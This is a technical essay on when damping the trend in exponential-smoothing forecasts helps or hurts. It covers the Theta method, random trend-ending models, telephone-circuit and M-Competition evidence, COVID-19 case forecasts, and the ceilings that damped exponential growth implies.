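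Doubling the deviations corresponds to setting a parameter θ to 2. In *Models for optimising the theta method*, Fiorucci, Pellegrini and colleagues (2016) give the general rule that the forecast keeps a share 1 − 1/θ of the slope. It therefore keeps half at θ = 2 and three quarters at θ = 4. At θ = 1 it keeps none, and the method is simple smoothing. Fiorucci and colleagues estimated θ from the data for each series and re-estimated the line every period. On the M3 series this was more accurate than always keeping half, which suggests that one half is only a convenient compromise.

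*The Theta Model*, a documentation page for the Python statistics package statsmodels, describes θ as determining how much the trend is "damped". But θ reduces every step of the trend by the same share, whereas a damping factor reduces later steps more. Halving the slope is reasonable when it is badly measured, and damping is reasonable when the slope may not last.

Theta remains hard to beat. In *The structural Theta method and its predictive performance in the M4-Competition* (Sbrana and Silvestrini, 2025), the most recent version outperformed all the other variants and benchmarks tested on the 100,000 M4 series.

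But estimation noise alone probably doesn't justify halving the slope in M4's yearly data. Castle and colleagues built an artificial process to resemble those data. Each simulated series has a permanent growth rate, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 3% a year and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Yearly noise is typically about 6%, with an occasional large shock. Because the noise accumulates, the error in a growth rate estimated from 27 yearly changes has a variance of 6²/27, or 1.3, compared with a variance of 9 for the true rates. That makes $k$ about 0.87, with estimates pulled towards 3% rather than zero. The large shocks and the noisier series justify somewhat more shrinkage, but still less than halving.

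Castle and colleagues used the simulated series to compare their trend-halving benchmark with Cardt, a more elaborate method that averages several forecasts, including the benchmark's. The table gives the errors, measured by symmetric MAPE. For the third row, they raised both the mean and the spread of the growth rates to 5%.

| Yearly data | Halved trend | Cardt |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, standard settings | 14.4 | 13.9 |
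| Simulated, half the noise | 10.6 | 9.2 |
| Simulated, faster growth | 16.6 | 14.7 |
| Real M4 series | 13.6 | 13.5 |

Halving did worst relative to Cardt when growth was fast or noise was low. On the real series, it was almost as good as Cardt. One likely reason is that growth rates are permanent in the simulation but change in real data, which gives a cautious forecast an extra advantage on real data. The real series also vary more in length than the simulated ones, which could explain some of the difference.

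### Trends that end

The damped trend began as a practical fix, and for over twenty years it had no good theory of when it would be the best method. McKenzie and Gardner (2010), in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, supplied one by treating the end of a trend as a random event. In their model, a switch $A_t$ equals 1 with probability φ and 0 otherwise, independently in each period:

$$y_t = \ell_{t-1} + A_t b_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

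$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + A_t b_{t-1} + c_1\varepsilon_t$$

$$b_t = A_t b_{t-1} + c_2\varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the period's random surprise, and the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ set how much the surprise changes the level and the trend. While the switch is at 1, the series follows the model behind Holt's method. When the switch falls to 0, the old trend disappears at once, leaving only the small trend created by the latest surprise. The damping factor φ is the probability that the current trend continues for another period.

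Suppose 1,000 shops each have sales of 100 and a trend of 10 a year, and φ is 0.8, so a fifth of the shops still growing stop each year. Later surprises average zero, so we can leave them out. After one year, 800 shops have grown to 110 and 200 have stayed at 100, so the average is 108. After two years, 640 shops are at 120, 160 are at 110 and 200 are at 100.

| Years ahead | Shops still growing | Sales of those shops | Average of all 1,000 |
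|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 110 | 108 |
| 2 | 640 | 120 | 114.4 |
| 3 | 512 | 130 | 119.5 |
| 10 | 107 | 200 | 135.7 |

The averages are exactly the damped-trend forecasts, even though each shop's sales grow at full speed until they stop growing. The limit is 140 because a trend lasts φ/(1 − φ) more periods on average, which is four when φ is 0.8, and four more years of growth add 40 units.

The damped curve is the best forecast here for minimising squared error because it is the average of the shops' paths. The best forecast for minimising absolute error is the median path, which rises to 110, 120 and 130 and then stays at 130, since fewer than half the shops are still growing in the fourth year. With real noise, the median would level off less abruptly. The forecast is also much less certain than the smooth curve suggests, because by the third year the shops are spread between 100 and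 130 even without ordinary noise. For this reason, McKenzie and Gardner warn that prediction intervals should be much wider than those from the standard damped-trend model, in which the trend fades steadily.

They had thought that a straight line described a series well but must eventually break down, so they saw damping as a precaution for long forecast horizons. The theory led them to argue instead that trends which can end at any time are closer to how most series behave, and that the straight line is an approximation that works over short horizons.

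Sbrana and Silvestrini (2022), in *Random coefficient state-space model*, found a simple way to estimate the model in which trends end suddenly, and tested it on yearly competition series. It beat every benchmark that used a single method on M3 and did about as well as Theta on M4. These results don't prove that trends do end suddenly, because McKenzie and Gardner showed that a model in which trends fade steadily gives the same damped forecasts, with the same φ, once the smoothing constants are adjusted. *Forecasting using a random coefficient autoregression* (2025) reports the related finding that letting a coefficient vary at random barely improved the central forecasts of a simpler model without a trend component of this kind.

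Harvey and Reimers favour the view that trends end gradually. They point out that animal populations, tumours and the spread of technologies tend to follow S-curves, because growth eventually outruns the resources that support it. Damping would also reduce the average forecast error across a collection of such series, provided that enough of them were near or past their inflection points.

Two assumptions in McKenzie and Gardner's model matter a great deal for any particular series. The chance of an ending is the same in every period, however long the trend has lasted. And when a trend ends, the next one is zero on average. If new trends instead average $m$, the expected step $j$ periods ahead is

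$$m + \phi^j(b - m)$$

and the forecast settles into growth of $m$ per period instead of levelling off. With $m$ = 4 and φ = 0.8, the shop's tenth-year forecast is about 161, compared with 136 when $m$ is zero. As with shrinkage, the forecaster has to decide what is normal for series of this kind. The standard damped trend assumes that no growth is normal.

### Adapting to each series

Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, offered practical forecasters another explanation. They pointed out that fitting α, β and φ amounts to choosing among at least eleven methods, because extreme values turn the damped trend into a simpler method. Holt's method is the case φ = 1. When β = 0, new data never revise the trend, so it is a fixed drift, which φ damps if it is below 1. When α = 1, the level is the last observation, and adding a drift gives a random walk with drift.

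They fitted the method to the 3,003 M3 series with two sets of starting values, one from a line through the first five observations and the other from a line through all the data used for fitting. The table gives the percentage of series for which the software produced each form.

| Fitted form | Start from first five values | Start from all values |
|---|---|---|
| Full damped trend | 43.0 | 27.8 |
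| Simple smoothing with damped drift | 24.8 | 23.5 |
| Random walk with damped drift | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| Fixed curve that levels off | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| Holt's method | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| Other undamped trends | 5.0 | 27.9 |
| No trend | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The top four rows all involve some damping and together cover 84% of series with the first set of starting values and 70% with the second. For yearly series, the figures are 71% and 57%. Gardner and McKenzie had expected the method to turn into simple smoothing or Holt's method quite often, but simple smoothing accounted for less than 1% of series.

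The 84% figure overstates the share of series with a current trend that is likely to fade. In the second, third and fourth rows, β is zero, so the starting trend shrinks by the factor φ every period and is never updated. With φ = 0.8, about 1% of it is left after 20 periods, and the forecast is practically flat. In these series, about two fifths of the total, the fit mostly reflects an early trend that has already died out. That supports the idea that trends end. Bad initial estimates from only five observations are unlikely to be the main cause, because the proportion was no lower when the starting line was fitted to all the data.

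Flexibility itself seems to matter less. Changing the starting values considerably altered the mix of fitted forms, but average error barely changed, from 13.5 with one set to 13.8 with the other. Gardner and McKenzie also acknowledged that procedures for picking a separate method for each series had not beaten the damped trend applied to all of them. Careful fitting does help. In *Fitting the damped trend method of exponential smoothing*, Gardner and Acar (2019) found that optimising the constants significantly improved accuracy over the coarse grid search common in practice. But a damping factor above 1 would also make the method more flexible, by allowing growth to accelerate, and few forecasters would expect that to help on average. The extra options that φ provides help by projecting less of the trend, which works because slopes are noisy and trends end.

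### A long, smooth, steep series

These explanations have different consequences for a series that has grown fast and steadily for a long time. With 30 years of data instead of 10 and the same noise of 18 units, the variance of the fitted slope falls from about 4 to 0.14. If the true slopes still have a variance of 4, $k$ rises from one half to 0.97, and estimation noise no longer justifies much shrinkage. If noise accumulates from year to year, the variance falls less, only in inverse proportion to the number of yearly changes, but a smooth series has little noise in either case. Steepness does not lower $k$, and if comparable series are also steep, there is little reason to pull the slope down.

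A flexible method would hardly damp such a series either, because the software would choose a φ at or near 1, as with the shop's perfectly regular sales. The competition results for the damped trend include series like this, on which the method was practically the same as Holt's. The results are therefore not evidence for imposing a factor of 0.8 or 0.9 on a series when a factor of 1 fits its data best.

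The trend could still end, and the fitted φ provides little information about that risk. In McKenzie and Gardner's model, a trend that has not yet been interrupted looks the same whether its chance of surviving each period is 98% or 100%. Software would fit φ = 1 in both cases, because the series contains no endings from which to estimate φ. Information about φ has to come from other series or from knowledge of what sustains the growth. Ten periods ahead, the difference is small, since a factor of 0.98 still projects nine periods' worth of growth. Fifty periods ahead, it projects 31 periods' worth, compared with 50 for a straight line.

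## On which series does damping make forecasts worse?

Damping makes forecasts worse when a trend is steady and lasts at least as long as the forecast. The best-known example is a collection of monthly counts of telephone circuits in one US state, where most of the series fell steadily. Damping worsened those forecasts less than the first results suggested, and a method other than Holt's benefited. Damping also worsened forecasts of the strongly trending series in the first M-Competition, and would have done the same for the worldwide count of COVID-19 cases for a few weeks in early 2020.

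### Telephone circuits

Fildes, Hibon and colleagues (1998), in *Generalising about univariate forecasting methods*, tested several methods on 261 series. Each series recorded how many circuits of one type were in service in one locality over 71 months. They forecast up to 18 months ahead from five starting dates, the first after 23 months of data and the last after 53. Holt's method had an average MAPE of 8.05% and the damped trend 9.72%, although the damped trend is usually the more accurate of the two. A method called the robust trend was more accurate than both, with an average of 6.19%.

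Grambsch and Stahel (1990), in *Forecasting demand for special telephone services*, designed the robust trend for telephone data, in which most monthly changes are small and a few are very large. The method treats the series as a random walk with drift and estimates the drift as the median of past monthly changes, after some complicated adjustments. Suppose a count changes by −2, −2, −2, −2 and +30 circuits in five months. The mean change is +4.4, which would imply growth, but the median is −2. The forecast starts at the last observed value and adds the estimated drift each month, with no damping.

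Holt's method beat the damped trend, a result so surprising that Armstrong asked for a replication. Gardner, who had co-invented the damped trend, carried it out with Diaz-Saiz. Their paper, *Exponential smoothing in the telecommunications data* (2008), describes about two thirds of the series as steady declines. In about a quarter, the count rose at first and then began to fall, in one case after 14 months. The remaining 25 or so have sudden jumps or other breaks, and nearly every series has outliers.

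They also added a method that suits steady trends, simple smoothing with a fixed drift:

$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + b + \alpha e_t, \qquad \hat{y}_{t+h} = \ell_t + h\,b$$

Here $e_t$ is the latest one-step forecast error and $b$ is the drift. New data move the level but never the drift, which the software estimates once from all the data up to the starting date. Theta uses the same equations with $b$ set to half the fitted slope. With the best fitting procedure for each smoothing method, the average errors were as follows (MAPE, in per cent):

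| Method | 1 month ahead | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | Average, 1–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust trend | 1.11 | 3.95 | 7.54 | 11.80 | 6.19 |
| Smoothing with fixed drift | 1.17 | 4.01 | 7.56 | 11.73 | 6.23 |
| Damped trend | 1.24 | 4.35 | 8.33 | 12.98 | 6.84 |
| Holt | 1.26 | 4.76 | 9.00 | 13.83 | 7.37 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.76 | 9.32 | 14.25 | 7.57 |

The damped trend now beat Holt's method, but smoothing with a fixed drift still beat both. Compared with the fixed-drift method, the damped trend's error was about 10% higher and Holt's was 18% higher.

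### What the new fitting changed

Gardner and Diaz-Saiz changed three things, one after another. The table shows the average MAPE over all 18 months after each change.

| Fitting procedure | Damped | Holt | Fixed drift | Theta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 1998 | 9.72 | 8.05 | – | – |
| Optimised constants | 7.82 | 8.10 | 7.37 | 8.47 |
| And trimmed data | 7.24 | 7.92 | 7.10 | 7.60 |
| And absolute errors | 6.84 | 7.37 | 6.23 | 7.57 |

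The first change was enough to put the damped trend ahead of Holt's method. Gardner and Diaz-Saiz could roughly reproduce the poor 1998 result for the damped trend with one of Gardner's old programs, which tried only a coarse grid of values for α, β and φ. A coarse grid can make forecasts much worse because small differences in φ have large effects at long range. For Holt's method, the old program gave clearly higher errors than the published ones at two of the five starting dates, and Gardner and Diaz-Saiz never found out why.

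The second change was to discard early data that no longer mattered. They compared the slope of the first 12 months with that of the next 11. If the slope had switched from rising to falling, they started the fit at the highest value in those 23 months. Without trimming, the software fits the earlier rise too, chooses a lower φ to allow for its end, and then applies that φ to a decline that continues. Trimming cut the damped trend's error by 0.58 points and Holt's by only 0.18, as one would expect if excessive damping was part of the problem.

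Finally, they chose the constants that minimised the average absolute error instead of the average squared error. Squaring makes one month that is 30 circuits off count as much as 225 months that are 2 circuits off, so a few outliers can determine the fit. This change helped the fixed drift most, lowering its error by 0.87 points.

The robust trend's 6.19% is the original 1998 figure, achieved on untrimmed data without any of this help. Smoothing with a fixed drift beat the robust trend at the two earliest starting dates, probably because the early reversals still made up much of the untrimmed data then. At the other three dates, smoothing with a fixed drift came a close second. In about 40% of fits the software set α = 1, which turns smoothing with a fixed drift into a random walk with drift, the same model as the robust trend.

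Gardner and Diaz-Saiz picked their procedures after plotting the data, and they call the trimming rule ad hoc. A forecaster working at the time might have fitted the methods less well. MAPE also slightly favours low forecasts, and on a falling series the straight trend gives lower forecasts than the damped trend. This bias should matter little with errors of 6 or 7%, and the median errors showed much the same differences between methods.

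### Why a constant drift won

Smoothing with a fixed drift is a special case of the damped trend, with β = 0 and φ = 1. Fitting a damped trend could therefore have produced something very close to the winning method for every series, but it often didn't. In a steady series, any revision of the slope is a response to noise. Holt's method extends each mistaken revision at full strength, while the damped trend lets it fade. That would explain how damping could improve on Holt's method even in data whose trends did not fade. When the slope was well estimated and held fixed, there were no mistaken revisions for damping to correct.

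Theta did worse here because it halves a slope that was already well measured. Its average error was about a fifth higher than that of smoothing with a fixed drift, and the gap grew from under 0.1 points one month ahead to 2.5 points at 18 months. On M3 and M4, the same halving had made Theta one of the most accurate methods.

When Fildes and colleagues applied the robust trend to the 1,001 series of the first M-Competition, simple smoothing and the damped trend both beat it. They found the telephone series much more alike than the M-Competition series. According to Madden and Coble-Neal (2005), in *Forecasting international bandwidth capability*, they thought the robust trend did worse than on the telephone series because the M-Competition data were more random. Armstrong objected in *Commentary on "Generalizing About Univariate Forecasting Methods"* that Fildes and colleagues had not fully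 described the conditions under which each method should be expected to win. Without those conditions, a forecaster can't tell which of the two collections a new series resembles.

The industry a series comes from is a poor guide to whether damping will make its forecasts worse. Madden and Coble-Neal forecast 58 daily series of internet traffic, which had almost no trend. Sixty days ahead, the typical error of Holt's method was 3.5 times that of the no-change forecast, compared with 1.8 times for the robust trend and 1.3 times for the damped trend.

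Holt's method did forecast better than the damped trend on a second set of telephone data. *Forecasting telecommunications data with linear models* (Madden and Tan, 2007) compares the two on 149 series from M3, all but six of which were falling. For the 29 monthly series, the median error 18 months ahead was 8.3% with Holt's method and 17.2% with the damped trend. For the other 120, the median error eight periods ahead was 3.3% with Holt's method and 5.0% with the damped trend. One period ahead, the two methods were nearly equal.

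This confirmation is weaker than it looks. The monthly series have 53 past observations and 18 hidden ones, and the others have 63 and eight. Both add up to 71, the length of the series that Fildes and colleagues used, so the two collections may well share a source. Some of the results also suggest faulty fitting. The damped trend's mean error on the monthly series at 18 months is 412%. The robust trend should start from the last observation, yet it missed by 13.6% one month ahead, while the no-change forecast missed by 1.3%.

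### Strong trends in the first M-Competition

In the first M-Competition, the fitting procedure mostly kept the damped-trend method from damping too much. In the 111-series subset, it damped only about four of the 20 yearly series, and Gardner and McKenzie found the method about as accurate as Holt's on yearly data. Its advantage over Holt's came from the quarterly and monthly series, where trends were much more erratic.

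Damping clearly helped on the yearly series in M3, so straight extrapolation isn't safe for yearly data in general. The 1985 subset had few yearly series, and they happened to trend strongly.

Lewandowski's FORSYS had no such protection, because it damped every series. When a series had a strong trend, its long-range forecasts fell well below the data. The exact formula was secret, but a simple example illustrates the problem. If a shop's sales are 100 and keep growing by 10 a year, a forecast with a damping factor of 0.8 will be about 130 for the sixth year, 19% below the actual sales of 160.

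FORSYS still did well on most series. Beyond eight periods ahead, its median error in the subset was lower than the damped trend's, but its mean error was higher at every distance up to 15 periods. Damping everything failed badly on a minority of series. A forecaster who has reason to think a particular series belongs to that minority should give little weight to the average.

### COVID-19

Spyros Makridakis, whose competitions had supplied much of the evidence for damping, chose not to damp his forecasts when COVID-19 began to spread. From the start of February 2020, he and Petropoulos published ten-day-ahead forecasts of confirmed cases worldwide, updated every ten days (*Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19*, Petropoulos and Makridakis, 2020). They used exponential smoothing with a multiplicative trend, which multiplies the level by the same growth ratio each day instead of adding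 the same number of cases. They assumed this trend would continue indefinitely and rejected S-curves.

They made this choice by judgement. An additive trend sometimes scored better on the usual statistical criteria, but the data looked exponential. Underestimating a pandemic would also do far more harm than preparing too much, so they preferred to err on the high side. That reason for publishing a high forecast would apply even if a damped forecast had a smaller expected error.

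The first forecast, made with only ten days of data, put the count for 10 February at 209,000. The actual figure was just under 43,000, so the forecast was 388% too high. Petropoulos and Makridakis suggested that China's restrictions had slowed the spread and that undercounting had made the error look worse. The second forecast was 7.7% too high. Then the virus took hold in South Korea, Iran and Italy, and the next two forecasts were 6.2% and 12.1% too low.

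Those percentages make the method look more accurate than it was, because a cumulative count includes cases already known on the day of the forecast. Between 1 and 11 March the count rose from 88,000 to almost 127,000. The forecast was 112,000, which implied about 24,000 new cases, but there were about 39,000. The forecast of new cases was therefore about 40% too low.

Petropoulos, Makridakis and Stylianou (2020), in *COVID-19*, later evaluated twelve rounds of forecasts up to the end of May and found large errors whenever the pattern changed. This happened in the first round, as growth slowed in China; in the fourth and fifth, as the virus spread to other countries; and in the seventh and eighth, as lockdowns took effect. The errors in the last four rounds were all below 3%. Only three of the twelve forecasts of cases were too low. In *IJF special section* (2020), a summary written in April,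 the three forecasters linked the forecasts that were too low in the fourth and fifth rounds to the spread outside China, and the later ones that were too high to an approaching plateau.

For a given level and growth ratio, damping lowers every forecast of a growing count, so it would have made the three low forecasts worse, just as the epidemic was becoming a pandemic. The forecasts in the other nine rounds were too high, so some damping would probably have improved them, especially the first. The record therefore supports an undamped trend only for a few weeks, or for a forecaster who considers low forecasts much worse than high ones.

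A more cautious method also came close during the fast growth of March. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2020), in *Short-term forecasting of the Coronavirus Pandemic*, worked with logarithms and, for most regions, averaged two forecasts, one with a strong trend and one with a weaker trend. From almost 60,000 cases in the European Union on 16 March, they forecast 250,000 around 25 March, and the count was 252,770 on 26 March. They still forecast too many cases for China, where the epidemic was largely over, and expected to do the same elsewhere once growth passed its inflection point.

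Petropoulos and colleagues compared the two approaches on deaths in the United States, over slightly different periods in March and April. Their undamped trend had an average error of 4.4% one day ahead, against 4.9% for the averaging method. Four days ahead, the averaging method was more accurate, with an average error of 14.0% against 16.3%.

An independent test during the second wave found a similar reversal. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) collected forecasts in real time from October to December 2020 and fixed the evaluation method in advance. One baseline was an exponential smoothing model like that of Petropoulos and Makridakis. The table compares its average error for weekly new cases with that of the no-change forecast.

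| Weekly new cases | Undamped smoothing | No-change |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1 week ahead | 15,383 | 18,475 |
| Germany, 2 weeks ahead | 44,481 | 32,690 |
| Poland, 1 week ahead | 22,497 | 28,164 |
| Poland, 2 weeks ahead | 60,079 | 52,890 |

Extending the growth improved forecasts one week ahead but made them worse two weeks ahead, as both countries tightened restrictions. For deaths, the undamped trend was more accurate than the no-change forecast at both horizons in Germany and less accurate at both in Poland. The test covered only ten weeks in two countries, but it included the kind of turning point that the early forecasts had also missed.

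### How to recognise a series that needs no damping

Low noise is the easiest feature to check, provided that the forecaster compares the noise with the trend. In a random walk with drift $b$ and noise of standard deviation $s$ per period, the typical error of a no-change forecast $h$ periods ahead is

$$\sqrt{h^2 b^2 + h s^2}$$

The average error of a no-change forecast grows with the square root of the forecast horizon if noise dominates, and in proportion to the horizon if drift dominates. In Madden and Tan's monthly telephone series, it rose from 1.3% at one month to 23.6% at 18 months, an increase of about 18 times. Noise alone would have made it only about four times as large. A forecaster can make the same comparison on past data before choosing a method.

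A common alternative measure of randomness can mislead. Madden and Tan, following Fildes, measured how well a time trend and the three previous values explain each observation. The telephone series scored as highly predictable, but a pure random walk, which has no trend worth extending, can also score well because each value is close to the one before it.

The slope also has to be steady, meaning that different stretches of the data should give roughly the same slope. The telephone series with early reversals fail this test over all 71 months but pass it if the forecaster starts after the peak. Outliers can also hide a steady slope, so comparing medians of the changes is safer than comparing means.

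Neither check shows whether the slope will last, so the forecaster also needs a reason to expect it to. For the telephone circuits, knowledge of the business implied that the counts would keep falling, which justified discarding the months in which they had risen. Some forecasting systems turn such knowledge into explicit rules. The reason has to hold for the whole forecast horizon. Contagion explained why COVID-19 cases would keep multiplying over the next ten days, but growth could be expected to slow later as governments intervened or the virus ran out of people to infect.

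## What does damping mean for a series that grows exponentially?

Holt's method, Theta and the robust trend all add the same amount in every period, and the competitions mostly tested damping against forecasts of that kind. People who extrapolate AI trends usually draw a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so their forecasts grow by the same percentage in every period. If a forecaster damps that line, the forecast levels off at a ceiling whose height depends strongly on φ.

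### A fixed yearly increase is already a slowdown

Suppose a quantity has doubled every year and now stands at 100, so it rose by 50 in the past year. A forecast that adds another 50 every year implies growth of 50% next year, 33% the year after and 9% in the tenth year, when it reaches 600. If the doubling continues, the actual value that year will be 102,400.

The damped-trend equations reproduce the doubling only if φ = 2, which makes the next increases 100, 200 and 400. In general, φ has to equal the growth ratio. Holt's method sets φ = 1, so it forecasts a drastic slowdown for this series even without damping. For a series growing by 3% a year, φ would have to be 1.03, and a straight line and an exponential give nearly the same forecasts over a few years.

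Some forecasters use a φ between 1 and 2, a method Gardner says is called "generalized Holt". But in their 1985 test on the M-Competition data, Gardner and McKenzie restricted φ to between 0 and 1, so their software could weaken a linear trend but could not produce exponential growth.

If a linear trend overshoots a given series, an exponential trend with the same level and the same latest increase overshoots it by more, because its forecast is always higher. The few tests of accelerating forecasts on ordinary business data are consistent with this. Brown's quadratic smoothing, which extends the curvature of a series as well as its slope, did so badly in empirical studies that, according to Gardner, it disappeared from the literature.

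But the argument relies on an average over business and economic series, most of which grow slowly or erratically. On a series that keeps doubling, a straight-line forecast doesn't overshoot. The competition results are therefore good reason not to fit exponentials to thousands of unexamined sales series, but they are little evidence about whether a quantity that has doubled every year for a decade is about to slow down. Testing that would require fast-growing series, with the straight line drawn on a logarithmic scale.

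### Damping the growth ratio

In 1969 Pegels proposed the kind of multiplicative trend that Petropoulos and Makridakis later used for COVID-19 cases. It estimates growth from the ratio of successive levels. Taylor (2003), in *Exponential smoothing with a damped multiplicative trend*, added a damping factor. With $R_t$ as the estimated growth ratio, the equations are

$$\ell_t = (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}R_{t-1}^{\phi} + \alpha y_t$$

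$$R_t = (1-\beta)\,R_{t-1}^{\phi} + \beta\,\frac{\ell_t}{\ell_{t-1}}$$

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = \ell_t\,R_t^{\,\phi+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^h}$$

When a series grows exponentially, the damping factor becomes an exponent on the growth ratio. If the quantity has been doubling every year and φ is 0.8, the forecast multiplies it by $2^{0.8}$, or 1.74, in the first year and by $2^{0.64}$, or 1.56, in the second. The ratio keeps falling toward 1 in later years.

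| Forecast from 100 | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued doubling | 200 | 800 | 3,200 | 102,400 | none |
| Multiplicative trend, φ = 0.8 | 174 | 387 | 645 | 1,188 | 1,600 |
| Straight line, 50 a year | 150 | 250 | 350 | 600 | none |
| Additive trend, φ = 0.8 | 140 | 198 | 234 | 279 | 300 |

The undamped straight line stays below the heavily damped multiplicative trend until the 30th year. Applying the additive damped trend to the raw numbers of an exponentially growing series slows the forecast growth twice, first by replacing the exponential with a line and then by flattening the line.

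A third option is to take logarithms of the data, fit the ordinary damped trend and convert the forecasts back. This gives the same forecasts as Taylor's method if the level, growth ratio and φ are the same, but the two methods estimate those numbers differently. If the software minimises squared errors in the original units, the last few observations of a fast-growing series dominate the fit because they are so much larger than the rest. In logarithms, a 10% miss counts about the same whether the quantity was 5 or 5,000, so logarithms are usually the better choice for a series that has grown a thousandfold.

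Taylor added damping out of caution. Taylor thought Holt's method would probably be safer than a multiplicative trend across a large and varied batch of series, even if more real series have multiplicative than additive trends, because its forecasts are more conservative. Since damping had improved Holt's method, it might also make the multiplicative trend safe to use. Taylor tested this on the monthly M3 series and reported encouraging results at a range of forecast horizons. Gardner judged that the additive damped trend, Taylor's method and a program that picks a smoothing model for each series performed about equally well overall on the same data.

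We should expect a near-tie on slow-growing data. If a series is at 100 and has been growing by 1% a month, then with φ = 0.9 the additive damped trend forecasts 107.6 after 18 months and the multiplicative one forecasts 107.9. If the series has been doubling every month, the additive forecast after 18 months is about 480 and the multiplicative one is about 20,000. Few monthly business series grow that fast, so Taylor's test could hardly show which kind of damping suits such series.

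Forecasters disagree about how useful the multiplicative methods are in ordinary work. Gardner called Taylor's method the most important practical advance in exponential smoothing since 1985. *A taxonomy of exponential smoothing methods*, from Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, leaves out multiplicative trends because they "tend to produce poor forecasts". The M4 benchmark that halves growth rates in logarithms did well and is a little closer to the AI case, but the yearly M4 series typically grew by only a few per cent a year.

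### The ceiling that φ implies

On a logarithmic scale, the forecast rises by φ/(1 − φ) periods' worth of current growth in total, just as it does on an ordinary scale. Converted back, this makes the ceiling

$$\ell_t\,R_t^{\,\phi/(1-\phi)}$$

For a quantity that has been doubling every period, φ/(1 − φ) is the number of doublings still to come. The table shows the size the quantity would reach, as a multiple of its present size.

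| φ | After 5 periods | After 10 periods | Doublings still to come | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.5 | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 13 | 58 | 9 | 512 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 197 | 19 | about 520,000 |
| 0.98 | 26 | 499 | 49 | about 560 trillion |
| 1 | 32 | 1,024 | no limit | none |

Moving φ from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the ceiling about a thousandfold but changes the next period's forecast by only 3.5%, a difference that would be hard to detect with one-step fitting. Setting φ to 0.8 implies that only four doublings remain, a strong claim that the forecaster should be able to defend on other grounds. At φ = 0.98, the ceiling is too remote to matter in practice, and only the gradual slowdown is relevant.

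The theory that trends end at random also gives a different result for exponential growth. Take 1,000 quantities that start at 100 and double every year, and suppose that a fifth of those still growing stop each year. After ten years, about 107 of them have never stopped and have reached 102,400. The median quantity stopped at 800. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 1,188, which is the damped forecast with φ = 0.8. The ordinary average is about 14,600 and is still rising by almost 60% a year, because the few quantities that never stopped outweigh all the others.

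For the shops whose sales rose by 10 a year, the ordinary average levelled off. With exponential growth, it levels off only if φ times the growth ratio is below 1. Here that product is 1.6, so the average keeps growing. A damped forecast in logarithms is therefore best for a forecaster who wants small squared errors on the log scale. Someone who needs the expected size of the quantity itself, for example to plan electricity supply, would need a much higher number, even if they agreed that trends end.

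### Converting φ between months and years

A monthly damping factor of 0.98 is equivalent to about 0.78 a year, and a yearly factor of 0.8 to about 0.982 a month. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos give no time unit for their usual range of 0.8 to 0.98. If the range is applied to monthly data, it corresponds to yearly factors from 0.07 to 0.78, so even its lightest damping is heavier than the heaviest damping when the same range is applied to yearly data. The missing unit may do little harm in a competition, where the monthly forecasts stop after 18 months and the software fits φ to each series. It matters much more when someone applies a typical textbook factor to a fast exponential.

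Suppose a quantity doubles every six months and a forecaster sets φ to 0.9. If φ is applied monthly, the forecast rises by nine months' worth of growth, or one and a half doublings, and levels off at 2.8 times the present value. If φ is applied yearly, the forecast rises by nine years' worth of growth, or 18 doublings, and levels off at about 260,000 times the present value.

AI developers release models at irregular dates, so there isn't a natural period to use. Gardner describes formulas by Wright that adapt simple smoothing and Holt's method to irregular observations, and a damped trend can be adapted in a similar way by raising φ to the power of the time elapsed. It is clearer still to state how long the growth rate takes to halve, which is the same in any unit:

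$$\text{half-life} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \phi}$$

A damping factor of 0.98 a month gives a half-life of about 34 months, and 0.8 a year gives about 37 months. Stating the half-life also lets someone who knows the field, but not the statistics, dispute a claim such as "the growth rate will halve in three years."

### The logistic curve

The best-known S-curve is the logistic:

$$y(t) = \frac{L}{1 + a\,e^{-rt}}$$

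Here $L$ is the ceiling, $r$ is the early growth rate, and $a$ sets the timing. The growth rate at any moment is $r(1 - y/L)$, so it falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. A quantity at 1% of its ceiling still grows at 99% of the early rate, and at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, it grows at half the early rate.

A damped trend in logarithms forecasts a different S-curve. Writing $L$ for its ceiling, the forecast is

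$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = L\,e^{-c\,\phi^h}, \qquad c = \frac{\phi}{1-\phi}\ln R_t$$

This is the Gompertz curve, another standard growth curve, with its inflection point at about 37% of the ceiling. In the doubling example with φ = 0.8, the yearly increases grow until the fifth year and then shrink. If the current level is already above 37% of the implied ceiling, as it is for most slow-growing business series, the forecast flattens from the start.

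From a level of 100, with a ceiling of 1,600, a damped forecast whose growth rate falls by a fifth each year reaches 645 in the fifth year. A logistic curve with the same ceiling and an early growth rate of one doubling a year reaches 1,089. The logistic curve stays close to exponential growth for longer, then slows more sharply. A steady exponential record is therefore compatible with a logistic future, but it fits less well with a growth rate that has been falling every year.

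### Why early data say little about the ceiling

The same property makes a logistic ceiling very hard to estimate. Let $E(t) = (L/a)\,e^{rt}$ be the pure exponential that the curve follows at first. Multiplying the top and bottom of the logistic formula by $e^{rt}/a$ gives

$$y(t) = \frac{E(t)}{1 + E(t)/L}$$

The data can determine $E(t)$ well. Given $E(t)$, the ceiling $L$ affects the curve only through the term $E(t)/L$, which is tiny while the quantity is far below the ceiling.

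Suppose a quantity now at 100 has roughly doubled every year, and compare two logistic curves that pass through today's value, one with a ceiling of 10,000 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000,000. The curves never differ by more than 1% in the past, but ten years from now the first is at about 9,100 and the second at about 92,900. If the observations have even 5% noise, no fitting method can reliably tell which curve they came from. A longer history would barely help, because the term $E(t)/L$, through which the ceiling affects the curve, halves with each year further back, so nearly all the information about the ceiling is in the most recent observations.

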